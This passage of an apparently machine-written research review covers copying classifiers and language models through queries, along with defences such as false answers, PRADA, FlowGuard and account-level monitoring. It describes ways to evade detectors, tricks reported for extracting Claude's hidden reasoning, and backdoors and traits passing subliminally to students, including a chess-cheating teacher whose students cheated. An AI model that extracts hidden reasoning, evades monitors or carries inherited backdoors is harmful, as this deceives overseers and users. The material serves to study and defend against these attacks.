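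The limit for synthetic queries is also close to a price that a service has charged. At \$0.0001 per query, the 20 million queries would cost \$2,000 and produce a student with about 88% accuracy. CaBaGE's 8 million hard-label queries would cost \$800 and produce one with about 89%. Both would cost less than the \$2,400 for human labels, but both copies would be less accurate than the classifier that the attacker could have trained with those labels.

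### What extra queries add to real images

Shafran and colleagues then gave attackers different shares of the teacher's real training data. In most tests, the attacker could send as many queries as there were training examples, and filled the rest of those queries with noise or photographs from other collections. For DFME, they allowed 20 million synthetic queries. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the training data improved by up to 50% from extra queries, but one with half the data gained at most 1.4%.

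The type of extra query mattered most for attackers with little real data. With 500 real photographs and soft labels, a student reached 47.24% accuracy when the remaining queries were noise and 75.33% when they were photographs of house numbers. With 5,000 real photographs, adding noise raised accuracy only from 79.21% to 82.56%.

Attackers with plenty of real images also gained little from the teacher. Students reached nearly the same accuracy, and learned at about the same speed, whether they were trained on the teacher's soft labels, its hard labels or the true labels. The teacher only saved these attackers the work of labelling, which they could have paid people to do.

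### False answers outside the data region

Attackers with few real images did benefit from synthetic queries. Shafran and colleagues argue that this works only because the teacher's answers outside the data region give information about its boundaries inside that region, as in the toy example with a single straight line. To test this, they changed the teacher's answers outside the region and left most of its answers inside unchanged.

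1. The teacher computes its class probabilities for a query, with a softmax temperature of 2. If the top probability is above a threshold, such as 90%, the service returns the teacher's real answer.
2. Otherwise, the service compares the query with a set of stored reference points and finds the nearest. Each class has five, and each point is the centre of a cluster of that class's training examples.
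3. Each reference point has its own fixed reshuffling of the classes. Queries near one "cat" point might always come back as "lorry", and those near another as "frog".
4. The service draws the scores for its false answer from a statistical model of the scores that real lorries or frogs receive, so the answer looks genuine.

The raised temperature is necessary because networks often classify noise with high confidence. At the normal temperature of 1, the CIFAR-10 teacher gave 59% of random images a top probability above 90%. At a temperature of 2, only 0.00001% of them exceeded that threshold.

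Keeping the false class consistent also matters, because an attacker could average out random wrong answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that random errors increase the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor. Averaging doesn't help if the service labels the same region "lorry" every time.

The false answers removed most of the benefit of extra queries. Whether those queries were noise, photographs from other collections or DFME's 20 million queries, the student's accuracy fell close to that of an attacker who used only the real images, and sometimes below it. Attackers with the fewest real images lost the most. In a test with house-number photographs, the student's answers matched the false ones more often than chance, so it had used some of its capacity to learn boundaries unrelated to the task.

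An attacker could avoid the false answers by sending only natural inputs, but would first need to know what these look like. Shafran and colleagues argue that anyone with enough data to know this would again be using the teacher only for labels.

The effect was weaker for text. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and the extra queries were Wikipedia sentences, random sequences of real words or random strings of letters. Wikipedia sentences and random words share much of their vocabulary with the real data, so the teacher was often confident about them and the service gave its real answers. False answers removed more of the benefit of random letter strings, which contain few real words.

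This protection also gave ordinary users some false answers, because the teacher is unsure about some natural inputs too. The table shows the share of real test inputs that received a false answer and the accuracy users would see.

| Threshold | CIFAR-10: false alarms | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Sentence pairs: false alarms | Sentence pairs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 83.6% |
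| 75% | 7.4% | 91.4% | 9.1% | 81.9% |
| 90% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 32.8% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 40.5% | 60.4% | 71.1% | 49.6% |

At a threshold of 99%, almost every real photograph got a false answer. Accuracy fell to 2.32%, below the 10% expected from guessing, because the reshuffling is designed to avoid the correct class. Low thresholds did users little harm but barely hindered attackers. Shafran and colleagues present the method as a way to measure how much attacks depend on answers to inputs outside the data region, and say that a practical defence would need further work. They expect a better detector of unnatural inputs to separate users from attackers more cleanly.

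### Where the cost argument fails

The argument holds only if the attacker can get labels cheaply elsewhere. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data are an exception. A radiologist charges far more than 4 cents to read a scan, and hospital records are harder to obtain than ordinary photos. Even millions of synthetic queries may be cheaper for an attacker than collecting and labelling real medical data.

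Some attackers don't need an accurate copy. At \$0.0001 per query, the 6,400 labels behind Papernot and colleagues' second MetaMind student would have cost 64 cents. That student was too inaccurate to count as a success by Shafran and colleagues' standard, but most of the altered digits made with it fooled the target. Shafran and colleagues also leave out attacks that recover exact weights, which have a different aim and usually need far more queries.

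Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers. They found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared, because the attackers' knowledge, access and goals differed so much. No single price can therefore show whether copying a model is worthwhile. They also point out that the law protects models as trade secrets, and that an owner loses this protection if the model leaks. The owner's loss can therefore be much larger than the attacker's saving.

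### Detecting queries that look unnatural

A service could also try to recognise an attack from its queries and refuse to answer. PRADA, an early detector, measures the distances between each customer's queries. It is based on the assumption that these distances roughly follow a bell curve for natural queries, and it raises an alarm when they fail the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard statistical test for such a curve. Synthetic queries can fail this test because of how attackers make them. For example, when Papernot and colleagues made new images by changing every pixel of existing ones by 0.1, many were almost exactly the same distance from their originals.

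*FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested the PRADA detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 200 real images and 200 queries from each of two attacks, MAZE and DisGUIDE. PRADA detected 84% of the MAZE queries and 83% of the DisGUIDE queries, with no false alarms. When the attacker spread the same queries over 100 accounts, PRADA detected none of them.

That second result is partly due to the small number of queries. With 200 queries and 100 accounts, each account sends two, which gives PRADA only one distance to examine. An attack with 8 million queries would send 80,000 from each of 100 accounts. To keep to two per account, the attacker would need 4 million accounts. Spreading queries across accounts weakens any detector that looks at one customer at a time, but a real attacker would need far more accounts than the 100 in this test.

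FlowGuard, the detector that Schwarzer and colleagues propose, judges each query separately, so the number of accounts makes no difference. It uses a network trained on legitimate inputs to transform random noise gradually into realistic examples. Running the transformation backwards shows which noise $z_0$ would have produced a given query $x$, and the detector computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0(z_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial z}(z_t, t)\right) dt$$

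The first term on the right is high if $z_0$ is typical noise. The integral measures how much the transformation $f_\theta$ spreads neighbouring points apart on the way to $x$, which makes each one less likely. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result is below a threshold. In one small example with a threshold of 5,000, five real photographs scored between about 8,479 and 16,886, and five MAZE queries scored between about −1,504 and −1,349.

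In the full test, FlowGuard caught 96.5% of the MAZE queries and all the DisGUIDE queries, whether they came from one account or 100. It also blocked 17% of the real images. If attackers sent 1% of a service's queries, FlowGuard would block about 97 queries from attackers and 1,683 from ordinary customers out of every 10,000. A different threshold might avoid most of these false alarms while still catching DisGUIDE, whose queries almost all scored below the real images, but MAZE's scores overlapped more with those of the real images. Schwarzer and colleagues developed FlowGuard for software that protects energy networks, but they tested it only on CIFAR-10 and ran each test once.

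*Adaptive misinformation*, which Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed in 2020, gives misleading answers to suspicious queries instead of blocking them. It works on the same principle as the false-answer test above, but the answers come from a second network trained to be wrong. It also depends on telling unnatural queries from natural ones.

### When the queries look natural

None of these detectors tests for copying itself, so an attacker can avoid them by choosing more natural queries, such as the pictures that Shi and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about FlowGuard could train a generator to produce queries that score well on it. Even unrelated photographs may pass. Schwarzer and colleagues cite earlier work in which similar models gave house-number photographs higher likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs they were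 trained on. House numbers were also among the more useful extra queries for copying a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, proves a limit that applies to any detector that sees only queries. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, a group of innocent customers happens to send queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as an attacker's accounts. A detector that catches the attacker with probability $\beta$ must also flag this group with probability $\beta$, so it raises false alarms in at least a fraction $\pi\beta$ of weeks. If the service tolerates false alarms in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

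$$\beta \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1% and such a group is present in one week out of ten, the detector can catch the attacker at most 10% of the time. If such a group is always present, the limit is 1%, which random alarms would also achieve.

Khilar also tested detectors on a public log of real chatbot conversations, adding 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics were unusually similar. When the added accounts sent questions from a training collection, the detectors caught them in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Detectors that examined accounts one at a time had caught almost none in earlier tests. When the added accounts mixed in natural prompts, only one of the three main detectors still caught them, in 50% to 96% of weeks.

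The detector did not rely on these queries looking unnatural. In one comparison, it caught accounts sending maths questions written by people more often (94%) than accounts sending machine-generated ones (79%). But for the same reason, it couldn't tell copying from other coordinated work. Innocent groups that ran a standard maths test through the chatbot from three or ten accounts triggered it in 79% to 80% of weeks.

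Avoiding detection had a cost, at least in this experiment. Khilar trained a small student on 3,000 queries from each kind of campaign and measured how much its maths improved. The campaigns that evaded every detector gave at most 42% of the improvement that an easily detected one gave. A formula in the same paper suggests why. If a share $p$ of ordinary queries is useful to the attacker, an attacker who sends $n$ queries can include only about

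$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\,\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

more useful ones than ordinary users would before a detector that already knew which accounts to watch could notice. In Khilar's data $p$ was 1.48%, so 12 weeks of queries, 19,680 in all, would normally contain about 291 useful ones, and the attacker could add about 51.

An attacker hidden among many more customers would be harder to find. The added accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each main test. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector was reliable without frequent false alarms. An attacker who built up traffic slowly could also distort the detector's baseline for a normal week. If the attacker forwards requests from real users, the queries may follow the same pattern as everyone else's, in which case the theorem implies that detection is almost impossible.

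### The copying of language models in 2026

AI companies reported several very large campaigns to copy language models in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, according to Khilar. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed much larger numbers to individual companies:

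| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Main kinds of query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | software engineering and other long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | its own customers' requests |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | captured Claude reasoning, sent back for cleaning |
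| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | its users' conversations and coding sessions |

The queries Anthropic describes were ordinary, readable text. Its February example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request that many real customers might make. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. It traced the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure details, sometimes with supporting evidence from other companies.

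The attackers also wanted the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers. Some told it to write out that reasoning between tags or translate it into other languages. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot and DeepSeek took the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its full reasoning, pasted it into a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text. A person couldn't read such a reference, but the trick worked because the reference pointed to stored reasoning, not because of how a model responds to meaningless input.

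Attackers had little reason to use random words. Krishna and colleagues' student models had already learned more from Wikipedia text than from nonsense, and a company with its own chatbot has millions of real requests to send. This fits Shafran and colleagues' finding that most of the benefit comes from natural inputs, while the teacher mainly supplies labels. But their conclusion about cost doesn't apply here, because a "label" from Claude may be a finished program with the reasoning behind it, which might take a person hours to write, whereas a CIFAR-10 label costs 4 cents.

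According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek were forwarding requests from people who thought they were using another chatbot. Khilar expects such queries to be the hardest to detect from their content, and a filter such as FlowGuard, which looks for unnatural inputs, would have no basis for blocking them. Anthropic could still use account records, which Khilar deliberately excluded from the detectors.

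Anthropic's later defences aim to limit what attackers can extract from Claude. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data attackers collected by around 90% to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage caps for persistent abusers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. That is far lower than FlowGuard's 17%, but the classifier has an easier task, since few ordinary customers try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Anthropic also bills attackers for blocked queries, which raises the price of each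 answer they obtain. It acknowledged that these measures had cost it significant revenue.

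## What else does a student inherit when it learns from meaningless inputs?

A person can check labelled photographs for mistakes, but can't tell a useful label from a harmful one when the image is static. A student trained on static may also pick up things from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case, *subliminal learning*, in which a student acquires a trait or skill of its teacher by training on data that seem unrelated to that trait or skill.

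### Learning digits without seeing any

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reproduced Cloud and colleagues' version of this with handwritten digits.

1. Build a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that stand for nothing. Set its weights at random and save a copy.
2. Train the network on 50,000 MNIST digits, using only the ten digit outputs. This is the teacher.
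3. Give the teacher 60,000 images of random noise and record its three extra outputs.
4. Start the student from the saved copy and train it to match those three outputs on the noise.
5. Test the student's ten digit outputs on real digits.

The student was never trained on images of digits or on outputs that represent them. Across 100 runs, it still classified an average of 55.28% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Its accuracy ranged from 26.31% to 76.04%.

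The extra outputs carry information about digits because they share the network's hidden layers with the digit outputs. Training the network to read digits changes those layers, which also changes the extra outputs, even though nobody trained those outputs directly. A student that learns to reproduce the changed extra outputs tends to change its own hidden layers in a similar way, and its digit outputs depend on those layers.

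Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a set of controls on a network with one hidden layer:

| Student's starting weights | Weights that training could change | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
| same as the teacher's | all | 75.16% |
| same as the teacher's | hidden layer only | 73.11% |
| same as the teacher's | extra outputs only | 8.37% |
| different | all | 9.52% |
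| same as the teacher's | none | 8.37% |

The skill therefore passes through the hidden layer, and only when teacher and student start from the same weights.

### Why the student's changes follow the teacher's

A network with a single hidden weight $w$ shows the idea. An input $x$ produces the digit score $awx$ and the extra output $bwx$. Learning digits changes the teacher's $w$ by $d$, so on a noise input $u$ its extra output now differs from the student's by $bdu$. To shrink this gap, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the student's $w$ by

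$$\eta \cdot bu \cdot bdu = \eta\, b^2u^2\, d.$$

Since $b^2u^2$ can't be negative, the student's weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's did, whatever the noise looks like. If the student instead starts with different weights, $v$ in the hidden layer and $c$ for the extra output, the step becomes $\eta\,cu^2\,[\,b(w+d) - cv\,]$, which may be positive or negative regardless of the sign of $d$.

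Li and colleagues work this out for a network with many weights:

1. The teacher takes one training step on a digit, which changes its hidden-layer weights in the direction that reduces its error.
2. That step also changes the teacher's extra outputs on a noise image.
3. The student, starting from the same weights, takes one step towards those new outputs.
4. The student's step changes its own ten scores for the digit by approximately

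$$\Delta z \;\approx\; \eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top} g, \qquad M = W_z\, K\, W_h^{\top}.$$

Here $g$ is the direction in which the scores should move to reduce the error, and $\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the student's and teacher's step sizes. $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the weights of the digit outputs and the extra outputs. $K$, the *kernel*, measures how much a weight change prompted by the noise image affects the hidden layer's response to the digit. The matrix $MM^{\top}$ plays the part of $b^2u^2$, because

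$$g^{\top} M M^{\top} g = \lVert M^{\top} g \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So, to this approximation, the student's scores never move in a direction that increases its error on the digit. If the two networks start from different weights, two unrelated matrices replace $M$ and $M^{\top}$, and the scores can move in any direction. The theory therefore predicts no transfer without shared starting weights, which matches the controls.

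It also predicts that having very few extra outputs will limit what the student can learn, because every change has to pass through them. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply from one extra output to ten, then levelled off, with the best students reaching only about 83%.

The guarantee covers one step on one digit. Over many steps, the weights drift and different digits interfere with each other. Li and colleagues argue that these disturbances average out while the helpful part accumulates, but they assume this rather than prove it. Kitkana and Arora's measurements support their argument. They compared each of the student's steps with the step that would most improve its digit reading. The two were about 89.6 degrees apart on average, nearly a right angle, but on 78% of steps the student moved slightly in the helpful direction. When they removed the helpful part from each step,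 accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before, so monitoring that match alone would not have shown which student had learned to read digits.

### Why noise works better than digits here

Noise was the weakest transfer set in ordinary distillation, but Li and colleagues found that it passed on more of this hidden skill than real MNIST images did. Images with shuffled pixels or one constant value passed on even less.

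In ordinary distillation, the student has to learn the teacher's answers from scratch, so it needs varied labels and images with some structure. In the digit experiment, the shared starting weights already link the extra outputs to the digit outputs, so the inputs only have to expose how the teacher's hidden layers changed. Noise varies every pixel independently, so it tests many combinations of weights, much as any sufficiently varied inputs are enough to solve for the weights of a linear model. Real digits test fewer combinations because their corners are always black and their other pixels tend to vary together.

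Li and colleagues attribute this to structured images having little kernel overlap with the task. This makes sense for unrelated pictures, but it is odd for MNIST images, which should overlap strongly with each other. The variety of the whole set of images may matter more than the overlap of any one image. Their image tests used only MNIST, where students had also learned fairly well from noise in ordinary distillation, so noise may lose this advantage on harder photographs.

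### Ten images made for one starting network

Meaningless images can depend on particular starting weights even when there is no teacher. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, compressed the 60,000 MNIST training images into ten synthetic ones, one per digit. They began with random pixels $\tilde{x}$ and a network with weights $\theta_0$, and calculated the weights after one training step on those pixels:

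$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tilde\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\,\ell(\tilde{x}, \theta_0).$$

They then repeatedly measured the error of $\theta_1$ on real digits and adjusted the pixels and the step size $\tilde\eta$ to reduce it. In the final version, three passes over the ten images raised the network's accuracy on real digits from 12.90% to 93.76%.

These images often look like random noise, and they don't work well for a network with different starting weights. Wang and colleagues therefore made another 100 images designed to work with many random sets of starting weights. The new images show recognisable features of their classes, but training on them gave an average accuracy of only 79.5%, compared with 77.1% for training on the average of each digit's real images. On CIFAR-10, 100 synthetic images gave 54.03% accuracy with one known set of starting weights and 36.79% with random ones.

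A linear model shows why a few images can't suit every start. With $M$ images as the rows of a matrix $X$ and targets $t$, one step gives

$$\theta_1 = \Big(I - \frac{\tilde\eta}{M}X^{\top}X\Big)\theta_0 + \frac{\tilde\eta}{M}X^{\top}t.$$

The result is independent of $\theta_0$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires at least as many images as there are weights, or at least 784 for 784-pixel images. Ten images can't remove the influence of the starting weights, so their design has to take those weights into account.

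Wang and colleagues also used the method to make images that caused a well-trained classifier to mistake one class for another after a single training step, while still classifying the other classes well. The attack worked on networks they had not used to make the images.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In the usual test with language models, a teacher model is told to love cats and then writes sequences of numbers. A student that starts from the same model trains on those numbers and then answers questions about its favourite animal. When Li and colleagues tried this with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, the original model named cats in 3.1% of answers and the student in 91.1%. A student whose teacher had not been told to love cats named them in 2.9%. The preference was passed on most strongly when the teacher responded to prompts made of random numbers (90.8%), followed by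 gibberish (63.1%) and medical questions (34.3%).

A short instruction can make a model fond of cats. *Beyond Owls*, the October 2026 paper with the numerical task, tested whether a student could acquire a skill it didn't have. The task was to predict how a small random network turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher learned this from 50,000 examples, then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday requests. The experimenters removed any list or answer that contained words from the task's instructions or any digits. The table shows the average error on new examples.

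| Source of the predictions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.05 |
| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 3.73 |
| Best linear formula | 4.48 |
| Always giving the average answer | 5.46 |
| Student trained on the teacher's text alone | 5.88 |

The probabilities covered the 32 most likely continuations at each point in the text. Training on them closed 39% of the gap between always giving the average answer and matching the teacher (1.73 of 4.41 points). Training on only the words the teacher wrote taught the student the form of the answer but none of the calculation. The student always answered with four whole numbers, which the original model had done only three times in 3,000 attempts, but it did worse than if it had always given the average answer.

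Text alone was enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The teacher's own accuracy was 95.2%.

A trait learned from text can also change how a model handles pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a model that processes both words and images, and trained 56 students on number sequences. In 53 of them, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards those of pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, the average shift was 5.44% of the distance between pictures of that thing and pictures of similar things. When a student whose teacher favoured cats supplied the text input to an image generator, the share of cats generated for one prompt rose by 8.9 percentage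 points. Students with a favourite colour had almost no such effect.

Students often inherited the teacher's topic rather than its opinion. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. Students did inherit the teacher's opinion of the colour crimson, naming it as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

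### How much depends on the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect in language models is fragile. LoRA is a cheap way to retrain a large model. It leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, $r = 8$ means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 17 million. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at middling values of $r$, and not at all when they trained every weight. The instructions at the start of the conversation mattered too. In one test, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when these were the same as in training and in 12.9% when they were missing, compared with 8.9% before training.

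Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training such as LoRA. They attribute it to a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal values. Telling the teacher to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector, and the student learns to add a similar one. When Blank and colleagues undid this change in the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared.

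A single vector doesn't explain everything the student learns. In *Beyond Owls*, a vector fitted directly to the random-network task explained 39% of the variation in the answers on whole numbers, about the same as the student's 38%. On inputs halfway between whole numbers, these figures fell to 11% for the vector and 29% for the student. The digit experiment doesn't use LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' criticism applies only to language models.

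Sharing a starting point also seems less essential for language models than for the digit networks. Letter counting did not pass from Qwen to a model from another family, whose accuracy was 9.8% before training and 9.5% after. But in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a Qwen model's numbers began to name cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer between models with different starting weights, training text and designs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that transfer requires teacher and student to have matching internal structures, and that they must start out alike only if training on similar data doesn't produce those structures. On that view, the weak transfer between different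 language models could come from structures that they all develop by training on similar text.

### Poisoned teachers

A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a model. For example, an image classifier might answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture has a small grid (the trigger) in its corner, and otherwise work normally. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone who downloads such a model and distils it without natural data also copies the backdoor. They trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different trigger.

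Students that learned from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 photographs did not pick up the backdoors, but students trained with three data-free methods did. Attack success, which is how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen answer, was above 90% for three to eight of the ten triggers, depending on the method. One method trains a generator, as DFME does, to produce images on which the student and teacher disagree. Another also rewards images that look more natural, and the third cuts patches from a single photograph. The table shows six cases, in per cent.

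| Training images | Trigger | Accuracy | Attack success | Accuracy with defence | Attack success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | watermark | 82.7 | 93.9 | 78.2 | 22.5 |
| Generated | corner grid | 71.9 | 96.9 | 68.3 | 0.7 |
| Generated, more natural | watermark | 89.1 | 99.0 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| Generated, more natural | corner square | 88.3 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 6.0 |
| Patches of one photograph | watermark | 82.3 | 100 | 62.3 | 21.8 |
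| Patches of one photograph | corner grid | 79.8 | 99.6 | 78.2 | 14.5 |

A generator that looks for images on which the student and teacher disagree can find the trigger by itself. At first the trigger changes the teacher's output but not the student's, so images that contain something like it produce that disagreement. The patches are harder to explain because nobody had put a trigger in them. Hong and colleagues conclude that the poisoned teacher's labels are enough to pass on a backdoor. They suggest that the watermark resembles random noise, which some altered patches may happen to approximate.

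Some backdoors did not transfer to the student. In the main test of the plain generator, triggers spread faintly across the whole image mostly failed, with attack success as low as 0%. The corner grid transferred from a deeper teacher only 4.6% of the time.

The first part of Hong and colleagues' defence shuffles the internal channels in the teacher's last few layers and checks which images keep their label. An ordinary image's label depends on many channels and usually changes, but a trigger depends on only a few, so an image that keeps its label is suspicious. The method then steers the generator away from suspicious images or gives them less weight in training. The second part, which can be added near the end of training, searches for a single pattern that changes the student's answers to most images and trains the student to ignore it. This took only about 3% more time in one test, but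 the table shows that it sometimes lowered accuracy a lot. It could also remove backdoors that owners insert to prove that someone has copied their model.

*Beyond Owls* shows that backdoors can also pass through number sequences. Its teachers answered in French for 95.5% of prompts containing a woman's name. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for 90,000 number sequences did so for 23.5% of these prompts, and for none with men's names. Without the probabilities, a student needed 4.5 million sequences, and its rate reached 17% at one point before falling to 8.5%. In another test, students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The paper presents these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but does not establish how often it would happen in commercial training.

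Checking training data for hidden traits is difficult but possible. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that detects such effects in the data and expresses them as a readable instruction. Amjith and colleagues instead compared each student's weights with the original model's, and identified nearly every student's trait from the words that the changes favoured. This should be harder for a skill such as the random-network task, which doesn't correspond to any word. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that tracing a behaviour back to individual training examples isn't a reliable way to remove it. Kitkana and Arora tested a training method that keeps the student close to its original outputs early on, but average accuracy on digits fell only from 55.28% to 48.97%.

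### Where students depart from their teachers

A student can inherit a backdoor and still be a poor copy in other ways. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often students agreed with their teachers on natural test images. With a small digit classifier and enough training images, agreement exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-100, it stayed below 80% even after they added 50,000 synthetic images to the real photographs. The student had the same design as the teacher, so a perfect copy was possible in principle.

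The main problem was that the students didn't fully match their teachers even on the training images. With the 50,000 synthetic images, agreement on the training set was 95%, and with heavy alterations it could fall to 60%. In a simplified test, it reached only 83.3% after 5,000 passes through the data. Agreement on the training images rose to nearly 100% when the student started closer to the finished teacher, with weights 37.5% of the way from random values to the teacher's final ones. Starting from the teacher's initial weights made no difference, although subliminal learning depended on this in the digit experiment. Agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from unrelated starting weights.

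Adding noise or images from other sources to the training data made students worse on every measure that Stanton and colleagues used. But Rosenthal and colleagues' CIFAR-100 student, trained only on generated images, agreed with its teacher more than 86% of the time, the rate that Stanton and colleagues reached with their best alterations. Although the two studies used different networks and amounts of training, using millions of well-chosen queries may matter more than using natural-looking images.

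Agreement is also easy to misread, because two accurate models agree on many images just by both being right. Stanton and colleagues found that a student of one teacher often agreed with a different teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that agreement always fell short of 100%, although students that agreed more with their teachers tended to gain more from distillation. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports no significant correlation between agreement and performance, and on two sets of maths problems higher agreement went with worse results.

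Agreement matters more for *calibration*, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 90% of the images it labels with 90% confidence. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks into a single student, the student that agreed most with its teacher was always the best calibrated, even when it wasn't the most accurate. A student that learned from noise may therefore be accurate but poorly calibrated. Their students also trained on real photographs, so this is only indirect evidence about students trained only on noise.

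A student can also fail to inherit its teacher's robustness, as happened when Papernot and colleagues' student copied a digit classifier that resisted altered images. The student in *Beyond Owls* was also more fragile than its teacher. Writing the task's numbers as English words reduced the share of variation explained from 92% to 49% for the teacher and from 38% to 16% for the student, a proportionally larger drop.
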